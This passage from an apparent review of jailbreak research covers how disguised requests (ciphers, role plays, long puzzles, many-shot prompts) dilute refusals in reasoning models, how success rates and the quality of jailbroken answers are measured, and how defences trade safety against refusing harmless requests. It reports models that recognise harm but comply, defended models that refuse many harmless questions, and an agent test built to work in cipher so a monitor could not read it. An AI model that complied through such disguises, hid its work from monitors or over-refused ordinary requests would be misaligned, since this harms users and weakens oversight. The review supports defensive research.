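For this to reach *δ*, the number of safety steps must satisfy

*t* ≥ *k* × *δ* / (*η* (1 − *δ*))

The resulting theorem is that the safety reasoning needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to *k*, the number of harmless concepts. If *δ* and *η* are both 0.5, the model needs two safety steps for each harmless concept, so it needs eight for the pizza question, which has four such concepts.

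### What the theorem assumes

The conclusion depends on strong simplifications. Every concept has equal weight, although attention lets a model give one part of a prompt far more weight than another. The threshold is also so strict that, without reasoning, a single harmless concept would prevent a refusal. Real models are less fragile. In Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, a persona alone hardly reduced refusals.

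The theory also assumes that every safety step correctly identifies the harmful aim. Many cover tasks succeed before that point, because a model that hasn't decoded the word "pizza", or worked it out from the hints, cannot write such a step. The theory doesn't account for a model that recognises the harm but complies because the task pushes it to.

Each safety step is meant to teach the detector to respond to the harmful concept with a strength of 1. In the pizza example, the eight steps together push that response to 2.5, because the proof models learning as a single round that adds up all the corrections, even after the detector has reached its target. If the detector learned from one step at a time, its response would approach 1 and stop there. The signal for the whole prompt could then never exceed 1/5, and no amount of safety reasoning would bring it to the threshold of 0.5. The proportional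 growth therefore depends on how the proof models learning, and real models may not show it.

In this theory, ordinary puzzle reasoning neither strengthens nor weakens the signal, so the result doesn't depend on the total length of the chain of thought. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute the damage to the harmless reasoning.

### The share of reasoning spent on safety

To test the idea, Wei, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of reasoning tokens in safety-related sentences for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. They used plain and disguised requests from SORRY-Bench and jailbreak prompts at three levels of complexity from the Strata-Sword benchmark. The Strata-Sword requests are explicit at the first level, take a form such as role play at the second, and involve ciphers, code or logical traps at the third. The table gives this share separately for attempts in which the model complied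 and those in which it refused.

| Prompts | Reasoning tokens | Safety share, complied | Safety share, refused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, plain | 596 | 17.6% | 36.8% | 34% |
| SORRY-Bench, disguised | 743 | 15.7% | 27.9% | 50% |
| Strata-Sword, level 1 | 371 | 27.2% | 55.1% | 9% |
| Strata-Sword, level 2 | 712 | 18.7% | 41.9% | 36% |
| Strata-Sword, level 3 | 1,096 | 6.4% | 24.8% | 58% |

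Refusals had a much higher safety share than compliant responses in every row. As the prompts became more complex, the model reasoned for longer, its safety share fell, and attacks succeeded more often, so the total length of its reasoning did not protect it.

The link between safety reasoning and refusal comes partly from how the researchers measured safety reasoning. They counted a sentence as safety-related if it contained any of a list of character strings, including "harm", "risk", "avoid" and "cannot". A model about to refuse will naturally write that it cannot help, so the count may reflect the refusal rather than its cause. The method can also count unrelated sentences, such as "This square cannot be a 4" in a number puzzle.

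The table also gives safety reasoning as a share of the total, while the theorem concerns its amount. Multiplying each share by the average length gives a rough estimate of the amount, although refusals may have been shorter or longer than average. For refused prompts from Strata-Sword, the estimate is about 200 tokens at the first level, 300 at the second and 270 at the third. The initial rise fits the theorem, but the amount then levelled off. The share fell mainly because the rest of the reasoning grew. Since nobody measured *k* for these prompts, the figures are not a proper test of proportional growth.

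Experiments that add safety reasoning are more informative than counts of what a model happened to write. Wei, Zhang and colleagues trained models to analyse complex prompts at greater length, and attacks on those models succeeded less often, but the training also rewarded refusals. Yang, Yu and colleagues prevented most of a distilled Llama model's compliance with openly harmful requests by starting its reasoning with a single safety-related word. Fu and colleagues found a similarly large effect when they added a short reminder to the system prompt of GPT-4.1, which writes no separate chain of thought.

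These results support the view that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. They do not show that each harmless concept takes a fixed amount of safety reasoning to offset, because a very small prompt towards safety sometimes had a large effect. A direct test would keep a long chain of thought at the same length but replace some of its puzzle sentences with sentences about whether to answer. Moving those sentences from the beginning to the end would show whether their position matters as much as their number.

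## How much useful help a disguised request gets

Most of the success rates so far measure how often a model complied, which is weak evidence of how good its answers were. The shop's assistant might solve the letter puzzle, ignore the house rule and then give a completely wrong description of pizza. A judge that checks only for refusals would count this as a success, even though the customer learned nothing useful about pizza.

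The model sometimes misreads the puzzle and answers a different question. In other cases the disguise makes the request unclear, as in Tian and Tandon's larger bundles of tasks, where replies tended to leave out the target request. Decoding the request or staying in character may also make the model worse at answering the question itself.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that published attacks often got models to answer without giving useful help. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, read the full replies and found that most were vague or incoherent.

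### How the scoring rule changes the rate

Suppose ten customers send the shop's assistant the letter puzzle, and a judge scores the replies from 1 to 5.

| Score | Content of the reply | Number of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A refusal | 3 |
| 2 | General remarks about Italian food | 2 |
| 3 | A few pizza ingredients | 2 |
| 4 | A description that leaves out the baking | 2 |
| 5 | A full description | 1 |

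A yes-or-no rule that counts every response except a refusal as a success gives an attack success rate of 70%. The rate falls to 50% if success requires a score of at least 3, and to 10% if it requires a 5. A graded rule converts scores of 1 to 5 into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, then averages them, which gives 0.40.

Researchers use all of these rules. Early jailbreak papers often searched for standard refusal phrases and counted every other reply as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts scores of 3 and above, while *RedDarwin* (2026) counts only a 5, as Fu and colleagues did. Souly and colleagues' graded rule is

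score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Here a high score means a more useful answer to a forbidden request.

Counting only top-scoring answers can leave out partial answers that would still help someone, and a yes-or-no rule can include answers with no useful content. An average doesn't show how the help is distributed. A score of 0.40 could come from four full descriptions and six refusals, or from ten partial descriptions, and an attacker would probably prefer the four full ones.

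The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate, as it did for Tian and Tandon's bundles. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a comparison that gave one method 392 attempts per request and the other only one. With 392 independent attempts, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. They also sent requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023, 50 times each with highly random sampling. The judge marked at least one reply as a success for 83% of the requests.

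### Checking judges against people

Judges also make mistakes, and these can make two equally safe models look different. If *α* is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, an attack works half the time on each of two models, and the judge assesses 80% of the replies from each correctly. But the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second, so the expected reported success rates are 60% and 46%.

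Researchers often check their automated judge against human labels on a sample of replies. In their work on reasoning models, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 96 of 100 replies. Two people who checked the judge in *RedDarwin* agreed with it 95% and 96% of the time. In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), human judges gave slightly lower success rates than the automated judge but ranked the models in the same order.

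Other checks found automated judges less reliable. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three judges with the labels that two cybersecurity doctoral students gave 279 conversations. The F1 score, which falls with both missed successes and false alarms, was 86% for GPT-OSS-20B, 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 62% for Qwen3-8B. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe and that a GPT judge often disagreed with people about replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3.

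People also find some replies hard to classify. The three people in Lin and colleagues' check agreed with each other almost perfectly, but in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people agreed on only 76% of replies, less often than either agreed with the judge. High agreement with a judge may therefore mean that the sample contained few borderline replies.

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judging methods on the same replies. The best, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92% of 400 replies from older models and counted 6% of the failures as successes. StrongREJECT came second, with 90% agreement.

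JailbreakBench's method, which asks for a single overall verdict, did worse. On 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, it was right 85.5% of the time, but only 65% of the successes it reported were real. Those figures imply that it reported about 85 successes, about 30 of them false, where people had found 73. The ranking of the methods needs some caution, because the researchers who proposed JADES also built one of the two datasets.

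*A Coin Flip for Safety* is more pessimistic. It compared four common judges with 6,642 human labels of replies from four open models and found that the judges did little better than chance. But people labelled only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The result applies to doubtful replies and does not mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies.

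Ambiguous replies matter most when an attack makes many attempts, because each attempt is another chance of a false alarm, in which a harmless reply is counted as harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Even the human labels did not measure usefulness, because the labelers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even when its instructions would not have worked.

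### The jailbreak tax

To measure the quality of answers directly, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, compared a model's accuracy with and without a jailbreak. They define the tax as

jailbreak tax = (base accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / base accuracy

Base accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right when it has no rule against answering them. Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answers under the jailbreak, so refusals don't affect it. If the shop's assistant normally gets 80% of a pizza quiz right, but only 60% of the questions it answers in the letter puzzle, the tax is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25%.

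Few people can tell whether a dangerous answer is correct, so the researchers used questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then tried to overcome the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead reworded school mathematics problems to sound sinister, which made the model refuse most of them.

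The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks. An attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while one that shows the model many example conversations reduced it only a little. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers to more than 99% of the problems, yet accuracy fell by as much as 26%. Attacks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts.

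Refusal training itself did not cause the loss. When the researchers simply told the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to disregard the instruction to refuse, it answered as accurately as before. Souly and colleagues had found a related pattern with GPT-4o on ordinary exam questions, where the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusal tended to lower its scores most.

### Newer models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues tested Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found no sign that larger models lost less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues did find this pattern in newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, mostly ciphers, to harmless questions from five science benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, since a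 real attacker would do the same.

Across five Claude models, the average relative loss fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest, to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. The table gives those two models' accuracy on plain questions and their average accuracy under the jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
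| WMDP Bio | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| VCT Text | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 comes from CloningScenarios, a benchmark of long problems about laboratory procedures. Without it, the model's average loss would be about 3.5%.

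CloningScenarios also shows why a relative loss can mislead. Maximum reasoning effort raised Opus 4.6's jailbroken accuracy on it from 62.7% to 73.2%, but raised its plain accuracy more, from 75.8% to 97.0%, so the tax went up although the jailbroken answers got better.

### Reasoning, decoding and length

The table lists the benchmarks from least to most dependent on reasoning. To measure this dependence, Zhu and colleagues asked the models plain questions and compared their accuracy when they answered immediately with their best accuracy when they reasoned first. Reasoning added about 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall, and 25 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Under the jailbreaks, the models lost an average of 12.0% of their accuracy on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

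The link between reasoning and loss was strong for Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus models but absent for Haiku 4.5, which lost heavily on every benchmark. Haiku often failed to decode the question, so the amount of reasoning the question required made little difference. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because they used only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length.

Decoding ability explains much of the difference between models. In the GPQA Diamond transcripts of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, successful decoding and correct answers were closely correlated (*r* = 0.79). With jailbreaks that don't use ciphers, such as role plays, the stronger models mostly lost less than 10% of their accuracy.

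Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that added more tokens to a question generally came with a larger loss of useful help, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The correlation also held for ciphers and other jailbreaks separately. How unusual the text was, as measured by a model, did not predict the loss. Longer jailbreaks also tend to have more complicated instructions, so length may not be the cause.

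Models' growing ability to decode ciphers may also help explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from larger models. A better model can decode a cipher that its predecessor could not, but it cannot recover a detail that an attacker's rewriting removed from the question. The attacks with the highest tax in their study worked by rewriting, although the researchers told the rewriting model to leave the question itself alone. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two also used different models and counted unanswered questions differently.

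### What the science questions leave out

Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models. They used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones and assumed the loss would be similar. The questions were also multiple-choice, which makes them easier than most real requests, because someone who asks how to carry out a procedure doesn't supply four possible answers, one of them correct. In some tests, the researchers sent the answer options in plain text after the encoded question, so a model that had decoded only part of the question could use them as clues.

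Guessing also limits how large the measured loss can be. WMDP Bio has four options per question, so a model that understood nothing would still get about 25% right. Haiku 4.5's plain accuracy was 82.2%, so a drop to 25% would count as a loss of only about 70%.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training acted as a research agent on open-ended biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks lowered its scores by an average of 40%, with losses ranging from 2% to 76%. Five of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the researchers wanted the agent to work entirely in cipher so that a monitor could not read its work. The agent often reverted to plain text, so the test does not show what a fully hidden agent could do. A more skilled attacker might also lose less performance.

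### Safety arguments that count on poor answers

Developers sometimes defend the release of a model with a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough to deploy. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the question behind a safety case as whether different kinds of evidence together justify deployment. A developer could argue that only elaborate disguises get past the filters, and that these disguises ruin the answers. The complex ciphers that often evaded Anthropic's classifier fit this argument, since they reduced the models' accuracy by roughly a third.

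Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on this loss in answer quality. The strongest automated attack they tested evaded the classifier almost every time and barely reduced answer quality. Even after a substantial loss, a capable model can be more useful than a weaker one. Under the jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort was on average more accurate on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 was on plain questions.

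The quality of answers still matters when a developer decides how serious a jailbreak is. In one safeguards plan, Anthropic is most concerned about jailbreaks that extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive answers to most questions in a field. The company's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in 2026, measures how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools. It classes a jailbreak that adds nothing as informational only, and gives a lower grade to one whose results need an expert to sort good from bad.

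A developer that applies such a standard needs current measurements. It can infer little about Opus 4.6 from the loss of quality in Haiku 4.5, or about an agent's work over many steps from a result on multiple-choice questions. Zhu and colleagues recommend that risk assessments assume no loss unless someone has measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

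## Defences and their cost in refused harmless requests

Developers have to stop the model from answering disguised harmful requests. The shop could do this easily by having its assistant refuse every puzzle, role and long document. This would block the customer who hid the word "pizza" in a letter puzzle, but it would also block a customer whose puzzle hid the word "salad". A low attack success rate therefore means little without the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the defended model refuses.

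Researchers often measure over-refusal with XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Its questions are short and plainly worded, so they do not test whether a model with defences will still solve a harmless cipher or play a harmless role. Zhang and colleagues' harm gap compares harmful and harmless requests in the same disguise and would capture these refusals, but researchers who propose defences seldom report it.

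### Training a model to recall the rules

An assistant may work out the word "pizza" without checking whether the house rule covers it. OpenAI's deliberative alignment addresses this failure by training the model to recall written safety rules in its chain of thought. OpenAI reported in December 2024 that the method made its models harder to jailbreak and also less likely to refuse harmless requests. Both improvements are plausible, because a model with the rule's wording in its chain of thought can check that the rule covers pizza but not salad.

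Other researchers have tried similar training on small open models. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 examples that follows OpenAI's approach, according to *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). SafePATH trains a model to begin its reasoning with a short safety phrase. Fu and colleagues tested both on a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, using the requests they had stated openly or split into fragments.

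| Version of the model | Unsafe responses, stated requests | Unsafe responses, inferred requests | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28% | 66% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 0% | 18% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 0% | 45% | 36.4% |

Both kinds of training eliminated unsafe responses to stated requests, but not to requests whose aim the model had to infer. Both also made the model refuse more than a third of the harmless questions. Some of the improvement on inferred requests may therefore come from the model becoming more likely to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

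Over-refusal rates can differ widely between research groups, even for the same model and training data. A distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on STAR-1, refused 64% of harmless XSTest questions in tests by In and colleagues. Wei, Zhang and colleagues found that the same model complied with 78% of them, so it refused at most 22%. The two groups reported similar success rates for WildJailbreak jailbreaks against this model, at 52% and 49%. Small differences in over-refusal between papers are therefore weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

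### RAPO and its two stages

Wei, Zhang and colleagues claim that complex disguises require more safety reasoning, so their method, Risk-Aware Preference Optimization (RAPO), trains a model to begin every chain of thought with a safety analysis that goes deeper for more complex prompts.

The first stage uses 400 harmless prompts and 400 harmful ones from Strata-Sword, which has three levels of complexity. The researchers instruct the untrained model to write a safety analysis for each prompt, with more detail for higher levels, followed by its usual reasoning and answer. They then train the model on these texts without the instructions. They include harmless prompts so that the model does not learn to skip the analysis whenever a request looks innocent.

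Placing the analysis first makes it easy to extract and grade. It also reduces the risk that the model writes harmful material in its reasoning before it detects the danger.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training shifts it towards those with higher rewards. The reward for a response is

*A* = *R* + *G*

where *R* grades the safety analysis and *G* grades the final answer. *R* is 1 if the analysis suits the complexity of the prompt, 0 if it is too shallow or too long, and −1 if it is incoherent or does not deal with safety. *G* is 1 if the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

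Suppose the shop's assistant writes one hasty sentence about safety and then refuses to describe pizza. It earns 0 for the analysis and 1 for the refusal, a total of 1. If it first considers why the customer might have hidden a word and then refuses, it earns 1 + 1 = 2. If it analyses the request carefully but then describes pizza, it earns 1 − 1 = 0. The penalty for excessive analysis discourages the model from writing pages about safety in response to simple questions just to increase its reward.

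The table shows how often attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded before and after training, and the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered.

| Model | Attack success, before | After | Harmless questions answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3% | 7.4% | 99.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.9% | 15.8% | 97.6% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 68.7% | 5.6% | 96.0% | 93.6% |

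These reductions are large, and the success rates count harmful text in the reasoning as well as in the answer. The increase in refused harmless requests is much smaller than Fu and colleagues found for STAR-1 and SafePATH. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by less than three percentage points.

The jailbreaks in the second stage of training came from the same research project as the WildJailbreak test, so that test may overstate how well RAPO works. But attack success rates also fell on disguised requests from SORRY-Bench, from 31.2% to 5.7% for the DeepSeek model, so RAPO's protection extended beyond that project's jailbreaks.

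The contribution of the graded safety analysis is less clear. On Qwen3-1.7B, the first stage alone reduced the WildJailbreak success rate to 36.1%. Adding the second stage reduced it to 34.4% with a reward for only the analysis, 22.3% with a reward for only the final answer, and 15.8% with both. Most of the second stage's improvement therefore seems to come from rewarding the final answer, with a smaller gain from the graded analysis.

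RAPO may also be weak against encoded requests. The graded analysis must come before the model works on the task and exclude reasoning about the task itself, so a model that follows this format has to assess the letter puzzle before solving it.

### Fixing the decision before the reasoning

Chen and colleagues found that distilled DeepSeek models were much safer with their reasoning switched off. Their training method, PreSafe, is meant to make the same models decide as safely with reasoning on. This approach is consistent with Ri and colleagues' finding that a model's state at the start of its reasoning often predicts whether it will refuse.

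The researchers first record which requests a safe model refuses. This model can be the reasoning model itself with its reasoning turned off. They then train a small classifier to predict these refusals from the text of the request, and use it to estimate the probability of refusal for each request in a larger set.

Next, they attach an extra layer to the reasoning model. The layer reads the model's activations for the prompt, before any chain of thought, and tries to predict the same probability. When a prediction is wrong, training adjusts the model as well as the layer, so that its activations come to carry the decision more clearly. The total error to minimise is

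*L* = *L*_task + *λ* *L*_align

where *L*_align measures how far the predictions are from the classifier's probabilities. *L*_task trains the model to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason as usual about harmless ones, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. After training, the researchers discard both the classifier and the extra layer, so the finished model costs no more to run.

Across six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, PreSafe reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 51–64% to 14–25%. The distilled DeepSeek models had shown similarly low rates with their reasoning off, so the training seems to restore roughly the safety that reasoning had removed. Without the extra layer, the same training left the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a success rate of 53.6%, compared with 18.8% for the full method.

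The trained models refused 7% to 14% of 500 ordinary harmless instructions. That is high for instructions not chosen to sound dangerous, but the untrained models already refused 4% to 17%. The refusal rate rose with training in four of the six models and fell in the two Qwen3 models.

PreSafe's early decision, like RAPO's opening analysis, offers less protection when the forbidden subject emerges only during the reasoning. The researchers did not test encoded requests separately, so it is unclear how well PreSafe handles them.

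### How harmless examples change the balance

The problem lies in the order of the reasoning, according to In and colleagues. They found that reasoning models could identify harmful requests almost perfectly when asked to, yet often answered them. They suggest that training on mathematics and programming teaches a model to understand a problem and then solve it without first checking whether it should.

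The AltTrain method trains a model to restate the problem, assess in a sentence or so whether the request is harmful, and then either stop or solve the problem. The training set has 1,000 examples, normally 900 harmful and 100 harmless. Removing the assessment step from the examples raised the average rate of harmful responses from 14% to 32% on the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model.

Another experiment varied the number of harmless examples in the set. The table shows how this affected the same model's harmful responses and its refusals of harmless requests. Harmful responses are averaged over six collections of plain and disguised requests.

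| Harmless examples out of 1,000 | Harmful responses | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 84% |
| 10 | 6% | 78% |
| 50 | 11% | 52% |
| 100 | 14% | 32% |
| 500 | 73% | 2% |

The model refused nearly everything that looked dangerous when it had no harmless examples, and answered nearly everything when it had 500. A developer could make the first row look like the best defence by publishing only the middle column.

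This trade-off is not fixed, however. When In and colleagues enlarged the training set to 3,000 examples, the rate of harmful responses was 10% and over-refusal fell to 2.4%. They suggest that a wider range of harmful and harmless examples helps the model tell the two apart. Some over-refusal may therefore result from too little training data rather than being an unavoidable effect of making a model safer.

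### Adding a safety report to the prompt

A company that uses another developer's model usually cannot retrain it but can change what it reads. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has a second model examine each request first. If the request is clearly dangerous, the second model blocks it. Otherwise it writes a short safety report, which the main model reads before the request. This is meant to help a model that fails to detect harm behind a story or an educational pretext.

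The defence has two versions. In the simple one, a guard model with 4 billion parameters gives a verdict and a list of risks in about 28 tokens. In the other, an agent uses several tools to look for suspicious names, known jailbreak patterns and signs of harmful content, then writes a report of roughly 200 to 300 tokens. The table gives attack success rates for the reasoning version of Qwen3 on harmful requests from AdvBench. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-20B powered the agent.

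| Attack | No defence | Simple guard | Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent, GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False citations (DarkCite) | 82% | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| Disguise and reconstruction (DRA) | 98% | 67% | 1% | 15% |
| Story in one message | 75% | 46% | 7% | 26% |
| Story over several messages | 100% | 69% | 54% | 50% |
| AutoRAN | 88% | 70% | 54% | 27% |

The agent did better than the simple guard against every attack except DarkCite, where the result depended on the model behind it. But the attack success rates probably overstate the remaining danger, since Xu and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal or safety phrase as a success. With the simple guard, AutoRAN still succeeded 70% of the time by this measure, but the average harmfulness of the responses was only 1.30 on a scale from 1 (a refusal or safe reply) to 5.

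The rates also combine blocked requests with requests the main model refused after reading the report, so they do not show how much the report itself helps. Xu and colleagues do not report over-refusal either, so a guard that blocked every role play would score well in this table.

A mistaken report of no risk could make matters worse by misleading a model that relies on it. In one published example, the simple guard accepted a harmful request presented as teaching material and reported no risks. The main model then praised the user's educational purpose, though one example cannot show that the report caused this response.

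### A safety example at the end

SafeEnd adds a fixed example of a harmful question and a refusal after the user's request. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from PreSafe's developers, designed it for attacks that fill the prompt with examples of a model answering harmful questions (*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, 2026). These attacks don't use cover tasks, but they also surround the target request with a lot of other text.

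The defence worked best with the safety example at the end of the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model from 2024, the attack succeeded on 63.5% of HarmBench requests without a defence, 58.0% with the safety example at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Over-refusal on XSTest barely changed, rising from 9.0% to 9.2%.

The researchers explain the effect by treating each example in the prompt as a small training step. Harmful examples push the model's activations for the request towards compliance, and the safety example pushes them back. This cannot be literally true of the request's activations, because the safety example comes after the request and these models draw only on earlier tokens. The safety example must act later, where the model begins its reply.

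A chat model replies directly after the safety example, but a reasoning model may first write thousands of tokens about a long puzzle, so the example is no longer close to the answer. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, SafeEnd reduced the success rate of a gradual multi-message attack from 57% to zero. The tests did not include long puzzles, so SafeEnd's value against refusal dilution is unknown.

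### Steering activations towards refusal

Attention sharpening changes how a model distributes its attention, whereas *Self-Guard* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes its activations directly. It is meant for models that recognise a request is dangerous but comply anyway.

Self-Guard first surrounds the user's request with reminders to behave responsibly. To strengthen the effect of the reminders, the researchers take about 1,000 harmful requests and compare the model's average activations with and without them:

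*v* = mean(with reminders) − mean(without reminders)

While the model responds to a new request, they add a multiple of *v* to its activations:

*h′* = *h* + *λv*

Here *λ* sets the strength of the push. For each model, the researchers have to choose *λ* and the layers where they apply the push. The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak for three sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on.

| Model | No defence | Reminders only | Reminders and steering |
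|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3% | 16.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.3% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the reminders, which anyone can add without access to the model's internals. Zheng and colleagues report over-refusal only as part of an F1 score on XSTest, and that score also depends on how the model handles harmful requests. The score was lowest with no defence and highest with reminders alone. For Qwen3-14B, it was 0.871 with no defence, 0.931 with reminders alone and 0.910 with reminders and steering. Adding steering may therefore improve safety by a few points but reduce precision somewhat.

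The researchers searched the reasoning for words such as "harmful" and "illegal" to find out whether the models had recognised the danger. With reminders alone, these words nearly always appeared, even when the model went on to comply. But the reminders contain the word "harmful", so a model that merely repeated its instructions would also pass this test. The measurement may therefore overstate the gap between recognising harm and refusing it.

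Reminders also work less well on some models. When In and colleagues asked several distilled and fine-tuned reasoning models to analyse the user's intention first, the models still often complied. One small model wrote that a request was unethical and then carried it out because the user had asked.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

The defences described so far depend on the main model refusing at least some of the requests. A separate classifier can stop an answer even when the main model doesn't detect the harmful request at all. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025 for this purpose, mainly to block detailed help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic used to generate training examples.

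The first version had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. In Anthropic's automated test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the two classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by about 24%.

The classifier for the reply did not have access to the prompt, so it could miss harmful replies that looked harmless on their own. A few baking times and temperatures, for example, are more suspicious beside a prompt full of hints about dough and tomatoes. The successor, which Anthropic described in January 2026, therefore checks the prompt and reply together. To save compute, a lightweight probe on the main model's activations screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05%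 of ordinary traffic.

This rate is not comparable with the XSTest results, because XSTest consists entirely of questions that sound dangerous, while most ordinary users never ask about anything close to the forbidden subjects. The classifiers also cover only a few fields, whereas a model's own refusals have to cover everything from fraud to harassment. A biology student may encounter false alarms far more often than this average rate.

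Having a classifier read the whole exchange helps it catch requests that look harmless until the model answers them, but the classifier must understand both the request and the answer. Zhu and colleagues found that, for some complex ciphers, more than half of the requests still got past Anthropic's classifier. Reading the whole exchange also offers little protection when an attacker splits a harmful task across several accounts.

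### Tests against attackers who adapt

Tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker who is refused can try something else. Xu and colleagues tested Safety Context Injection with fixed attacks, and Chen and colleagues tested PreSafe with jailbreaks that had not been adapted to it. Hu and colleagues adapted only one of their attacks to attention sharpening.

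Wei, Zhang and colleagues tested RAPO against two methods in which a language model revises its prompts to get past the defence. Openly worded requests from JailbreakBench never succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B trained with RAPO, but the two methods succeeded on 17% and 19% of the same requests. The attacking model was Qwen3-1.7B without RAPO training, which is very small, so a stronger attacker would probably do better.

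In and colleagues tested AltTrain against an automated attacker that gradually steers a conversation towards a harmful goal, building on the model's replies. Models trained with AltTrain gave harmful responses 15% of the time on average, compared with 52.5% for the untrained models and 22.5% for those trained on STAR-1.

Skilled testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's newer classifier system. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, which is a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a forbidden field. This is stronger evidence than a fixed test, though it covers only the fields that the classifiers protect.

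OpenAI has also trained a model to generate attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained this model against a group of defending models that learned at the same time, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In one experiment, an attacker that could learn from the defender's replies succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. GPT-Red's training included jailbreaks, but the model's main purpose was to find prompt injections. In a new round of prompt injection attacks on GPT-5.6, it succeeded less than 4% of the time.

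OpenAI's later figures for GPT-6 Astra include jailbreaks, but give a single refusal rate for all the disguises combined. To judge a defence against cover tasks, an outsider would need separate rates for ciphers, inferred aims, long puzzles and role plays, as well as the refusal rate for harmless requests in each form.
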